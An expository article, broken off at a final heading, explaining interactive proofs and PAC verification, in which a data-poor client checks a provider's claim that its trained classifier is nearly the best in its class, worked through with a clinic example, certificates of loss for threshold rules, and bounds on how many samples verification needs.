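# Interactive proofs and PAC verification of claims about machine-learning models

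## Learned models, proofs and hardness assumptions

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker party that a claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. More recently, theorists have applied it to machine learning, where whoever trains a model usually has far more data and computing power than whoever relies on it. The claims to be proved are those a supplier would make, such as that a model is close to the best of its type, that its error rate is below some figure, or that a given answer is correct. The subject uses learning theory to define a good model, and complexity theory to define a proof when the person checking it has little time.

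Suppose a small clinic with a few thousand patient records wants a program that predicts from test results whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. It pays a company with millions of records and far more computing power, which sends back a classifier and claims that it is close to the best of its kind. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) uses a purchase of this sort as a motivating example. Cryptographers already have general protocols for delegated computation, which let a client confirm that a remote machine ran a given program on a given input. These would not help the clinic much, because the company could run its training program correctly on skewed records, and even with good data, training can get stuck and produce a poor model. The clinic needs to know how well the classifier will do on its own future patients,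 which depends on a population that neither side can describe exactly.

### What counts as a good model

The theory models the population as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, either 0 or 1. For the clinic, a draw from D is a random future patient's test results and whether that patient came back. A hypothesis is a function h from inputs to labels, such as "predict a return if this blood reading is at least 2". A hypothesis class H is a set of such functions, for instance all rules of that form, one for each possible threshold. A neural network with unset weights also defines a class, and each trained version of it is one member.

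The loss L(h) is the probability that h mislabels a fresh pair from D, so a rule that mislabels nine patients in a hundred has loss 0.09. L(H) is the best loss in the class (strictly the infimum, since no single member need attain it). The company's assurance is that h is ε-good, meaning that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. If the best threshold rule has loss 0.08 and ε is 0.02, any rule with loss at most 0.10 is ε-good, including the one with loss 0.09.

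Whether an error rate is good therefore depends on the class. An error rate of 15% may be remarkably good for one class and very poor for another. A problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero loss, as when a machine produces the label by applying a threshold to the reading. In the agnostic setting, learning theorists assume nothing about L(H). The clinic is surely in the agnostic setting, because two patients with identical test results can have different outcomes, and no function of the results gets both right.

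PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant defined in 1984, is the standard account of what it means to find a good hypothesis from data. An algorithm PAC learns H if, for every distribution D and every ε and δ above zero, it outputs an ε-good hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ when given enough independent examples from D. For example, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of outputting a hypothesis whose loss is within 0.02 of the best in H. The sample complexity of H is the smallest number of examples that suffices.

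That number depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single patient either way, but no threshold gives a 1 to the lower of two different readings and a 0 to the higher. If each of d hospital departments has its own threshold, the VC dimension is d. Goldwasser and colleagues restate the classical theorem that agnostic learning is possible exactly when the VC dimension d is finite, and that the sample complexity is then (d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor. With that many samples, the learner can simply pick the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

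### Measuring the loss of one model

The clinic cannot afford to learn, but it can test. It draws m fresh records, runs h on them and takes the fraction that h mislabels, which is the empirical loss. Each record contributes a 0 or a 1 to the average, and for independent draws Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from the truth: the probability that the empirical loss differs from L(h) by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

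m = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For an estimate within two percentage points (t = 0.02) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 3.689/0.0008, or 4,612 records after rounding up. If h mislabels 415 of them, the empirical loss is 9.0%, and the clinic can take the true loss to lie between 7% and 11%.

The formula does not include H or the complexity of h, so the clinic needs as many test records for a network with a billion weights as for a single threshold. The sample complexity of learning, however, grows with the VC dimension of H. With a VC dimension of 10,000 and ε = 0.02, it is on the order of 10,000/0.0004, or 25 million records.

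The calculation is valid only if h is fixed before the clinic draws its test records. If the company has seen them, it can return a lookup table that is right on all 4,612 and useless on everyone else. A milder version of this problem arises if the clinic reuses one small sample to estimate the loss of every hypothesis in H. Among very many hypotheses, some will look good by luck, so the sample must again grow to the order of d/ε² for all the estimates to hold at once. The claim that h is "nearly the best possible" requires so much data to check because L(H) depends on every function in the class, including those nobody has tried, and not just on h.

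In the realizable case the difficulty disappears. L(H) is zero, so an ε-good hypothesis is simply one with loss at most ε, and a test of h alone settles the matter. Goldwasser and colleagues have the client accept if h mislabels at most a fraction 0.9ε of the sample. Some constant times 1/ε² examples bring the empirical loss within ε/10 of the truth with probability 9/10, so the client then accepts a hypothesis with loss up to 0.8ε, and rejects one with loss above ε, with at least that probability. Learning in the realizable case takes at least of the order of d/ε examples, and since d can be as large as one likes, so can the saving. For small classes there may be none: at ε = 0.05 the formula above asks for about 60,000 records, far more than it takes to learn a single threshold. (Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how rare the errors are. Bounds that do would cut the number to the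 order of 1/ε.)

### Provers and verifiers

In the agnostic case, the clinic needs help from the only party that has the data, and that party has a motive to lie. In complexity theory, the prover is the powerful, untrusted party, and the verifier is the weaker party that checks its claims. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages about a statement, in which the verifier tosses coins, runs in polynomial time, and finally accepts or rejects. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false statement with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does. Repeating the proof k times reduces the soundness error to 2^(−k), so twenty repetitions make it less than one in a million. When the statement concerns a distribution, completeness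 also has a small error, because the verifier may draw an unlucky sample. PAC verification is an interactive proof after which the verifier either holds an ε-good hypothesis or has rejected, and it allows a failure probability δ for both completeness and soundness.

Soundness here covers provers with unlimited computing power. A weak verifier usually achieves this by keeping some of its randomness secret. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, randomly renames its dots, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, the renamed copy gives no information about the verifier's choice, so any prover answers wrongly half the time.

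Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Shamir showed that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (IP = PSPACE). Complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than NP, the problems whose yes-answers have short written proofs. The theorem does not always hold for oracle-aided computation, in which a program consults a source that the verifier cannot see inside, such as a human judge.

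The honest provers in those constructions need more computing power than any real company has. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore asked for doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time almost linear in the length of the input. The proofs must still hold against cheating provers with unlimited computing power. Goldreich gives the example of proving that a network of n points contains no t points that all link to one another. The prover takes about n^t steps and the verifier about as many as the size of the network, so for a thousand points and t = 4 they take roughly 10¹² and 10⁶ steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the most recent systems for verifiable computing back to Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the term "doubly efficient"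 to learning by requiring both parties to use time and examples polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and parameters of the class such as its VC dimension. The verifier can then gain only by needing fewer examples, or a kind that is easier to obtain.

### Arguments and what they assume

An interactive argument has the same form as an interactive proof, but its soundness condition is weaker because it covers only cheating provers that run in polynomial time. Goldreich's version also allows these provers some stored advice. As Thaler explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022), "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, so long as finding them takes an enormous amount of computing power. This weaker condition can allow arguments to use much less communication.

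Their soundness depends on a hardness assumption, an unproven statement that some computational problem has no efficient solution. Collision-resistant hashing is the standard example. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, say 256 bits. There are more files than strings, so some files must share a string. The function is collision-resistant if "it is hard to find two inputs that hash to the same output" (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, *State of the Art Report*, 2022).

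Kilian built an argument system on this assumption. The prover writes a long proof in a format where checking a few random positions reveals any error with good probability, then sends the verifier only a short hash of it. The verifier picks random positions, the prover reveals the proof's contents there, and the verifier checks them against both the claim and the hash. The prover cannot change the proof after seeing which positions the verifier picked unless it can find collisions in the hash function.

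If nobody can find collisions efficiently, no efficient prover can get a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Cryptographers prove this by turning any successful cheat into a method for finding collisions, so cheating is at least as hard as breaking the hash function. Nobody has proved that breaking the hash function is hard, but cryptographers have tried for years and failed. "Efficient" also describes how computation grows with the problem size, so the theorem alone does not tell us how much time or money a cheat would take at 256 bits. A method for finding collisions would remove the reason for trusting the argument, but would not necessarily let a prover cheat. A prover in a live exchange must also cheat before the exchange ends, so a collision found a year later is no use to it, whereas someone forging a certificate that can be produced at any time has no such deadline.

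Goldreich shows why we have no assumption-free argument systems except those that are also proof systems. If an argument system is not a proof system, an unlimited prover can fool its verifier but a bounded one cannot, so some problem solvable in polynomial memory has no polynomial-size circuits. Nobody knows how to prove that such a problem exists, and building such an argument system without an assumption would prove it.

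### Three kinds of condition

A hardness assumption is one of three kinds of condition that recur in guarantees about learned models. The three kinds fail in different ways, so it matters which kind a guarantee depends on.

Some conditions concern the data. The Hoeffding calculation requires the test records to be independent draws from the population on which the clinic will use the model, so a guarantee about this year's patients does not cover next year's if they differ. Many protocols require much stronger conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues have a protocol for sums of a few parity patterns (Fourier-sparse functions) that applies when the inputs are bit strings and every string is equally likely, which is far from true of medical records. A client can at least examine its own sample for signs that the conditions fail.

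Other assumptions concern the structure of the true labels, such as realizability or the Fourier-sparse protocol's condition that a fixed function noiselessly determines every label. A client can seldom confirm these easily, but their failure is sometimes harmless. In the realizable test above, a hypothesis with loss below ε is ε-good whatever L(H) is, so soundness holds without realizability. Completeness is lost, however, since an honest company whose best hypothesis has 8% loss would fail a test with a 5% threshold. Noisy labels would also make an honest prover fail in the Fourier-sparse protocol, because the verifier compares the prover's answers with labels it already holds and rejects at the first mismatch.

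No client can test a hardness assumption, and different results rely on such assumptions for different purposes. Kilian's argument is sound only if its assumption holds. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that learning parity with noise is hard, which means roughly that nobody can efficiently recover a hidden parity rule from random examples when some of the labels are wrong. They use this to argue that learning Fourier-sparse functions from random examples alone, without a prover, is infeasible. Their protocol is sound against computationally unlimited provers even if the assumption is false. In that case, the clinic could still trust an accepted model, but it would have had less need of the company.

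## PAC verification and the claims it checks

The clinic can measure the loss of the model it has bought, but it has too few records to find the best loss in the class and compare the two. PAC verification defines what the company would have to do to supply the best loss to a client that does not trust it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the definition in 2020 and presented it at a theoretical computer science conference the following year.

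### The definition

The setting has a hypothesis class H, a family of distributions, and two parties, a prover and a verifier, who do not know which member D of the family describes the population. Each party learns about D only through its own oracle, a data source it can call repeatedly. In the simplest case, both oracles return independent labelled examples from D, and the prover can draw more of them than the verifier. The oracles can also give different kinds of access to D. For example, a drug company might be able to make any compound it likes and measure whether it is toxic, while its customer has results only for a random batch. The company, as prover, then has an oracle for membership queries (requests for the label of an input it chooses), and the customer, as verifier, has an oracle for random examples.

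Both parties toss private coins and take turns sending messages. At some point the verifier stops and outputs either a hypothesis h or the word "reject". The class H is α-PAC verifiable, for a number α of at least 1, if there are a verifier V and an honest prover P that meet two conditions for every D in the family and every ε and δ above zero:

- Completeness: when V interacts with P, Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.
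- Soundness: when V interacts with any prover P′, however powerful, Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) > α·L(H) + ε] ≤ δ.

The probabilities are over the examples the oracles return and the parties' coin tosses. With α = 1, an accepted hypothesis is ε-good in the usual sense. A larger α allows a higher loss. If the best loss in the class is 8% and ε is 0.02, the verifier may accept a hypothesis with a loss of up to 10% when α = 1 and up to 18% when α = 2. This difference grows as the problem gets noisier, and once the best loss reaches 25%, a guarantee with α = 2 allows a loss above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

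A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete, and one that accepts everything is complete but not sound. A verifier could meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning H from its own examples, so a protocol is worth having only if the verifier needs fewer resources than it would to learn H alone.

Completeness covers only the honest prover P, so a company with a good model can still be rejected if it departs from the protocol, and a rejection is not evidence that the model is poor. Soundness limits how often a dishonest prover succeeds, but it does not guarantee that 95% of accepted models are good. If δ is 0.05 and a clinic deals only with dishonest companies, one attempt in twenty may succeed, and then every model the clinic accepts is bad. A dishonest company may also choose any hypothesis that satisfies the bound, including which patients its model gets wrong.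 The verifier's output need not be the model that the prover proposed, or even belong to H, and Goldwasser and colleagues call a protocol proper if its verifier never outputs a hypothesis outside H.

### When some hypothesis is perfect

In the realizable case, where testing h alone is enough, verification can take far fewer examples than learning. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the verifier estimates the loss of h to within ε/10, or one percentage point, with 90% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 14,979 examples, regardless of the hypothesis class. The pass mark is 0.9ε, or 9%, so h passes if it mislabels at most 1,348 of the examples. A model whose true loss is between 8% and 10% may pass or fail, so an honest company should aim for 8%.

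If the class has a VC dimension d of one million, learning takes on the order of d/ε examples. Ignoring constants, that is ten million, more than 600 times as many as the test takes. Learning and the test take the same number of examples when d is about 1,500.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that the result still holds if the best rule is imperfect, as long as its loss L(H) is at most ε/2, which here means 5%. An honest company that gets within three percentage points of the best rule has a loss of at most 8% and passes. But the clinic needs to know in advance that the best loss is small. If it is 14%, the clinic would have to raise its pass mark to about 15% to let an honest company through, and it would then also accept a model with a 15% loss when a rule with a 1% loss exists.

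### Why a 15% loss is hard to judge

Suppose the company offers a model with a loss of 15%, and ε is 0.02. The model's loss is within ε of the best loss in H if that best loss is 14%, but far from it if the best loss is 1%. The clinic's test gives 15% in both cases.

To accept with α = 1, the clinic needs a number ℓ of at least 13% and good reason to believe that every hypothesis in H has a loss of at least ℓ. The company could easily prove an upper bound on L(H) by sending one good rule for the clinic to test, but a lower bound has to hold for the whole class. The company also has an incentive to exaggerate the lower bound, by telling the clinic that readmissions are mostly chance and that nobody could do better than 15%. A rival could disprove this by producing a better rule, but the lack of a better rule wouldn't show that the company is right.

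The clinic may be unable to estimate L(H) from its own records. Suppose there are a million equally likely patient profiles and H contains every possible rule on them, so d is a million. In a fixed-label world, a single coin toss for each profile sets the outcome of every patient with that profile, and L(H) is 0. In a coin-toss world, a new toss decides each patient's outcome, and L(H) is 1/2. A clinic with 200 records has only a 2% chance of seeing any profile twice. If no profile repeats, it has 200 different profiles with random labels in either world, so no analysis of the records can tell the worlds apart. Repeats become likely only at around a thousand records, the square root of a million.

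In the fixed-label world, the company can help as the prover by sending the rule, which the clinic then tests on 20 fresh patients. A rule that is wrong half the time would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. In the coin-toss world, any rule the company sends will be wrong for about half of the patients, and the clinic cannot tell whether no good rule exists or the company is withholding one.

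A protocol for the agnostic case must therefore let the verifier check a lower bound on L(H). With α = 2 the bound can be weaker, and ℓ = 6.5% is enough for a model with 15% error. For some classes, the prover can send a short certificate that the verifier checks with far fewer examples than learning takes. However, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples.

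### Test sets, property testers and proofs about distributions

Buyers commonly check a model by testing it on data held out from training. In the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The model may be worthless even if that figure is accurate. If it predicts whether patients will come back, and 80% never do, then always predicting that they won't is also right 80% of the time. Shafer recommends comparing the model with a benchmark, which in PAC verification is the best loss in H.

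Some buyers don't need that comparison. If a regulator requires an error rate below 5%, a test on fresh records is enough to check it, and H is irrelevant. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives protocols for claims of this kind, including claimed results that are far from the best a model class can achieve. PAC verification is for a buyer who wants to know whether the same money could have bought something better, and the answer depends on the class that the contract names. A company that chooses a very small class has little to prove. For example, it could prove that it found nearly the best threshold on a single blood reading, even though a modest neural network using all the readings might do much better.

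Property testing is closer to the agnostic problem. In the version Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron introduced in 1998, a tester uses only random examples to decide whether L(H) is zero or at least ε. Tolerant testing, developed later, estimates L(H) itself, which the clinic lacks. However, a tester has no prover, and it returns a fact about the class, not a hypothesis. Without a prover, it can need many more records. In the example with a million profiles, a tester needs on the order of a thousand records to tell the two worlds apart, whereas a client that has the rule can confirm the fixed-label world with 20. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a class for which using a prover reduces the number of examples by a roughly quadratic factor compared with tolerant testing.

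In Chiesa and Gur's proofs of proximity for distributions (2018), the verifier has a prover as well as samples from D, and must decide whether D has some property or is ε-far from every distribution that has it. "Every hypothesis in H has loss at least ℓ" is one such property. Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the proof convinces the clinic that D is within ε of some distribution D′ with that property. For each h, the probability that h mislabels the patient then differs by at most ε between D and D′. This gives the clinic a lower bound of ℓ − ε on the best loss under D.

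The drawback is that the number of samples needed depends on the number N of possible outcomes, not on the VC dimension of H. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) gives the typical figures. Without a prover, estimating a distribution's entropy or its distance from uniform takes about N samples, while with a two-message proof the verifier needs only about √N (both up to logarithmic factors). Thirty yes-or-no test results have about a billion combinations, so the clinic would need some 33,000 records. The honest prover in this model knows the distribution completely. A real company would have to learn it from samples, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this takes a number of samples proportional to N, here about a billion patients. Their requirement of double efficiency rules out such a prover.

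Total variation is also stricter than the clinic needs, because it counts differences that don't affect the loss of any rule in H. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, replace it with a distance that compares only the losses of the rules in H. In their general protocol, the prover sends a hypothesis h* and a full description D′ of the population. The verifier uses its own examples to test whether every rule has nearly the same loss under D′ as under the real distribution D. If the test passes, the verifier can compute the best loss under D′ without further data and accept h* if its loss is close to that. The prover must still know the whole distribution, and Bun et al. don't try to keep its message short, so the protocol is more useful for showing how few examples a verifier needs than as a practical scheme.

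### Correct execution and good results

The company might offer a different kind of assurance, a cryptographic proof that it ran the program it advertised. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sorts existing systems by what they certify. All of them rely on commitments, which are short fingerprints of data or weights that prevent a company from changing either later.

| Proof of | What it certifies |
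|---|---|
| Inference | A committed model produced this output from this input |
| Training | Each update step ran as declared on the committed data and weights |
| Audit | Some stated fact about training, such as that the trainer added the promised privacy noise |

A proof of inference would prevent a provider from quietly serving a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. But these proofs take a lot of computation. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of one lightweight form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

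A flawless proof of every training step would not show that the model is good. A company that trained on records from a specialist heart hospital would pass every check, because the commitment establishes which records the company used but not whether they resemble the clinic's. A training run that got stuck at a poor model would also pass. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier should reject a poor result even when it is "the outcome of a correct computation".

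A proof of execution concerns a computation on a fixed input that the parties can write down or commit to, whereas PAC verification concerns a population D that neither party can write down and that the verifier can access only by sampling. As a result, PAC verification also doesn't check how the model was obtained. A company that found a good model by chance, or copied it from a competitor, can pass as long as it can carry out the honest prover's part. A client who cares whether the company respected patients' privacy during training also needs a proof of execution or an audit.

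In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer of a language model commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then chooses test sequences. The trainer proves the committed model's loss on those sequences without revealing the weights. This order prevents the trainer from fitting the model to the test, and the work of proving the loss does not grow with the length of the training run. If the auditor draws the sequences at random from the population that matters, the proof amounts to a held-out test on a model the auditor never sees. The proof concerns the model's results, but only L(h). It gives no lower bound on L(H), so it cannot rule out that a better model was achievable.

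PAC verification does not depend on how the prover arrived at its result, so it can also be used for claims that do not come from training a model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using it to check scientific studies. For some types of experiment, a second laboratory could confirm a finding with less new data than a full replication would need, or with data that is cheaper to collect. They add that most causes of the replication crisis, such as the incentives of researchers and journals, would remain. Mutreja and Shafer have extended the definition to other statistical algorithms, and *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) removes its dependence on agnostic learning and loss.

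### What soundness assumes

The soundness of PAC verification does not depend on a hardness assumption, so an advance in code-breaking would not help a dishonest company cheat. The proofs of execution that Xia and colleagues survey lack this protection. So does the audit of Liang and colleagues, whose definition of soundness covers only computationally efficient cheating provers.

Soundness depends on the verifier's data. The examples must be independent draws from the population the clinic cares about, and the company must not be able to tailor its answers to them. The definition includes the second requirement because Bun and colleagues let the cheating prover depend on D, ε and δ, but then take the probability of failure over a sample that the verifier draws separately. A clinic that accepts its test records from the company, or stores them where the company can read them, has no guarantee.

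Samples can easily fail to be independent even when nobody is dishonest. In the realizable test above, the clinic might collect its 15,000 records from 1,500 patients who each visited ten times. If a model is either right on all of a patient's visits or wrong on all of them, the clinic effectively has only 1,500 independent observations. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points instead of one, and a model with a true loss of 12% can have a measured loss below the 9% pass mark much more often than the clinic intended.

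The family of distributions in the definition is a further assumption, and Bun and colleagues separate three ways of treating it:

- Distribution-free verification keeps both conditions for every possible D.
- Distribution-specific verification fixes the distribution of the inputs in advance, for instance by assuming that all profiles are equally likely, and promises nothing if the assumption is false.
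- Testable verification requires completeness only when the inputs follow the expected distribution, but soundness always.

For a client who doubts the assumption about the data distribution, testable verification is clearly better than distribution-specific verification. If the clinic's patients do not fit the assumed distribution, an honest company may fail verification, but a dishonest one still has at most a δ chance of getting a bad model accepted.

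A client could also give up some of this security for a check that needs fewer samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) suggests that, under cryptographic assumptions, a prover might send short certificates that replace some of the verifier's samples, though this would require more communication. How many samples this could save is an open question.

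## Certificates of loss and the data they save

Goldwasser and colleagues have the company supply the missing lower bound on the best loss. The company sends a single message containing its model, a number ℓ and a certificate of loss. The certificate is a string that lets the clinic check, with its own records, that every rule in H has a loss of at least ℓ. The clinic estimates the model's loss on fresh records, checks the certificate, and accepts if the model's loss is not too far above ℓ.

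### Two points on a line

Take the threshold rules, which predict that a patient will come back if a blood reading is at least t. A certificate for this class is a pair of readings a and b, with a ≤ b. The company claims that two groups of patients each make up at least a fraction ℓ of the population:

- patients with a reading below a who came back
- patients with a reading of b or more who did not come back

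Every threshold rule mislabels at least one of these groups completely, so its loss is at least ℓ. If t is at most b, the rule predicts a return for everyone from b upward and is wrong about the whole second group. If t is above b, it is also above a, so the rule predicts no return for everyone below a and is wrong about the whole first group.

The clinic only has to estimate two probabilities to reach a conclusion about infinitely many rules. It doesn't need to trust the company's choice of a and b, since the argument works for any pair. A badly chosen pair gives smaller groups, so the company can prove only a smaller ℓ. If the true sizes of the two groups differ from ℓ by at most η in total, every threshold rule still has a loss of at least ℓ − η.

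### Why the certificate can lose half

Suppose there are only ten possible readings, all equally common, and the reading determines whether a patient comes back (1) or not (0). The table shows two such populations.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Best loss | Largest provable ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
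| Alternating | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 20% |

In the reversed population, the best threshold rule predicts that nobody comes back, and it is wrong about readings 1 to 4. The company can prove that no threshold rule does better by using a = 5 and b = 7. Four returning readings lie below 5, and four non-returning readings lie at 7 or above, so each group makes up 40% of patients.

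In the alternating population, a threshold of 6 is wrong about readings 2, 4, 7 and 9. Moving the threshold one step at a time switches the number of errors between four and five, so the best loss is again 40%. The pair a = b = 6 proves only 20%, because two returning readings lie below 6 and two non-returning readings lie at or above it. To prove 30%, the company would need three returning readings below a, which requires a to be above 6, and three non-returning readings at or above b, which requires b to be at most 5. But a can't be larger than b, so no pair proves 30%.

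The certificate counts only one of the two groups, because a rule might classify the other correctly. A threshold in the middle of the alternating population makes both kinds of error, and the certificate counts only half of them.

The company can always prove a lower bound of at least half the best loss. As t rises from the lowest reading to the highest, the share of patients who are below t and came back grows from zero, while the share who are at or above t and did not come back shrinks to zero. If readings vary continuously, the two shares are both equal to some value c at a threshold t*. Setting a = b = t* gives a certificate for c. The rule with threshold t* mislabels exactly these two groups, so its loss is 2c and the best loss is at most 2c. When many patients share the same reading, Goldwasser and colleagues get nearly the same result by letting the certificate count a stated fraction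 of the patients at a and at b.

The company may be able to prove only half of the best loss, so the protocol achieves PAC verification with α = 2. The clinic accepts if its estimate of the model's loss is at most 2ℓ + ε/3. Suppose ε is 0.02, the estimate is 15% and the company certifies ℓ = 7.5%. The clinic accepts, because the limit is about 15.7%. Allowing for errors in its own tests, it can conclude that the best loss is at least 7% and the model's loss is at most 16% (twice 7%, plus ε), though a rule with a 7% loss may still exist.

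For a single threshold, the protocol saves no data, because the clinic could learn a good threshold from about as many records as it needs to check the certificate.

### One threshold for each department

Certificates save data when the class is richer. Goldwasser and colleagues use multi-thresholds, a class of VC dimension d whose rules give each of the d departments in a hospital group its own threshold. The certificate contains a smaller certificate for each department i, made up of readings aᵢ and bᵢ and a number ℓᵢ. The company claims that each of the department's two mislabelled groups contains a share ℓᵢ of all the hospital group's patients. If so, any threshold in department i mislabels at least that share. The losses add up across departments, so every rule in the class has a loss of at least ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_d.

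The clinic must now check 2d claimed shares, and their errors add up. If it estimated each share separately from m records, its estimate of a share p would typically be off by about √(p/m). With 2d groups of about equal size, the total error would be about √(2d/m). For 10,000 departments and a total error of 0.02, the clinic would need about 50 million records, and learning the thresholds directly takes a similar number.

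But the clinic already has the company's figures, so it only needs to check whether the whole list is right or substantially wrong, without estimating the shares itself. Statisticians call this identity testing, which means using samples from one distribution to decide whether it is the same as a fully described distribution or far from it. The clinic sorts each of its records into one of 2d + 1 cells, one for each claimed group and one for all other patients, and compares the results with the company's list.

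The test takes far fewer records than estimation because it only counts coincidences, which are pairs of patients in the same cell. Suppose the company claims that n cells are all equally likely. Two random patients then fall into the same cell with probability 1/n. If the true distribution is at total variation distance ε from the claimed one, the probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/n, because any unevenness makes coincidences more common. A sample of m records contains about m²/2 pairs, so if the claim is true, the clinic expects about m²/(2n) coincidences, with a standard deviation of about m/√(2n). If the claim is off by ε, the expected number rises by at least 2ε²m²/n. This excess stands out once m is on the order of √n/ε². When the claimed shares are unequal, the clinic can cut the larger cells into slices, so that all slices would be about equally likely if the claim were true. With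 10,000 departments and ε = 0.02, the test takes on the order of 350,000 records, compared with 50 million for estimation.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a weaker bound than this. They use an older identity test, and their verifier needs about √d·log d/ε⁶ records. Learning takes about d/ε², so even at ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, their bound guarantees that verifying takes fewer records than learning only above about 60 billion departments. They expect a better test to replace ε⁶ with ε², and later protocols for closely related classes achieve this or come close.

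An honest company needs far more data than a learner would. An identity test guarantees acceptance only if the claimed list is almost exactly right. If the clinic wants to catch total errors of 2λ, the company's own errors must add up to no more than λ³/(300√d·log d). A test that also tolerated moderate errors would need nearly as many records as estimating the shares from scratch. The honest company's sample therefore grows as d³, while a learner's grows as d. For 10,000 departments, d³ is 10¹², more than a hundred times the number of people alive, so no company could act as the honest prover at that scale, though the theorem still shows how few records a verifier can manage with.

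### Whether the company's help is really needed

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that meeting even the lenient guarantee with α = 2 and estimating the best loss each take at least on the order of d/log d records without a prover. The clinic therefore can't get the same saving by working alone, or by estimating the best loss itself and using the company only to supply the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues start their proof from a counting problem. There are d possible items, and each item either never occurs or occurs with probability at least 1/d. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved that it takes on the order of d/log d random draws to tell whether, say, a quarter or three quarters of the items ever occur. Goldwasser and colleagues turn the draws into patients by tossing a coin for each patient. On heads, they draw an item i and create a patient in department i with a low reading who came back.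 On tails, they pick a department at random and create a patient there with a high reading who did not come back.

Within a department, any threshold must mislabel either the low group or the high group. The high group always has probability 1/(2d). The low group has at least that probability if the department's item occurs, and zero otherwise. Each department therefore adds 1/(2d) to the best loss if its item occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so the best loss is half the fraction of items that occur. It is 12.5% if a quarter of them occur and 37.5% if three quarters do. So a method that could estimate the best loss from few records could also solve the counting problem with few draws.

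A learner with α = 2 could solve it too. The learner would return a rule with a loss of at most 25% + ε if a quarter of the items occur, while every rule has a loss of at least 37.5% if three quarters occur, so a quick test of the learned rule would tell the two cases apart. A prover makes the problem much easier because it can give the clinic a list of the departments that have returning patients with low readings, and checking the list takes far fewer records than compiling it.

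### No class needs fewer than about √d records

PAC verification can offer at most a quadratic saving in records. Mutreja and Shafer proved a lower bound of √d/ε² records for every class of VC dimension d, provided that the verifier must handle all distributions and has α = 1. Before this result, it was conceivable that some classes would need only about log d records.

The proof uses d patient profiles that the class can label in every possible way, all equally common. In one population, every patient's outcome is a fair coin toss, so every rule has a loss of 1/2. In the other, each profile's coin is slightly biased, coming up "return" with probability 1/2 + ε for some profiles and 1/2 − ε for the rest. A rule that predicts the more likely outcome for every profile has a loss of 1/2 − ε.

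A tester could use a verifier to tell these two populations apart without a company acting as prover. The tester knows the fair-coin distribution, so it can play the honest prover for that population while giving the verifier records from the unknown one. If the coins are fair, completeness means that the verifier will probably accept some rule, which must have loss 1/2. If the coins are biased, soundness means that the verifier will probably either reject or output a rule with loss noticeably below 1/2. The verifier therefore needs at least as many records as it takes to tell the populations apart, which Paninski had already shown is on the order of √d/ε².

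The required sample size again depends on how often profiles repeat. Only repeated profiles help distinguish the two populations, because the direction of each profile's bias is unknown. Two patients with the same profile have the same outcome with probability 1/2 if the coins are fair and 1/2 + 2ε² if they are biased. Detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs. A sample of m records has about m²/(2d) pairs with matching profiles, so m must be on the order of √d/ε².

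Allowing α = 2 would not remove the dependence on √d. The best loss in the fixed-label world described earlier is zero, so doubling it changes nothing. The clinic still can't tell that world from the coin-toss world until profiles repeat. The test for the realizable case avoids the bound only because it assumes that the best loss is close to zero.

### Sending a table of the population

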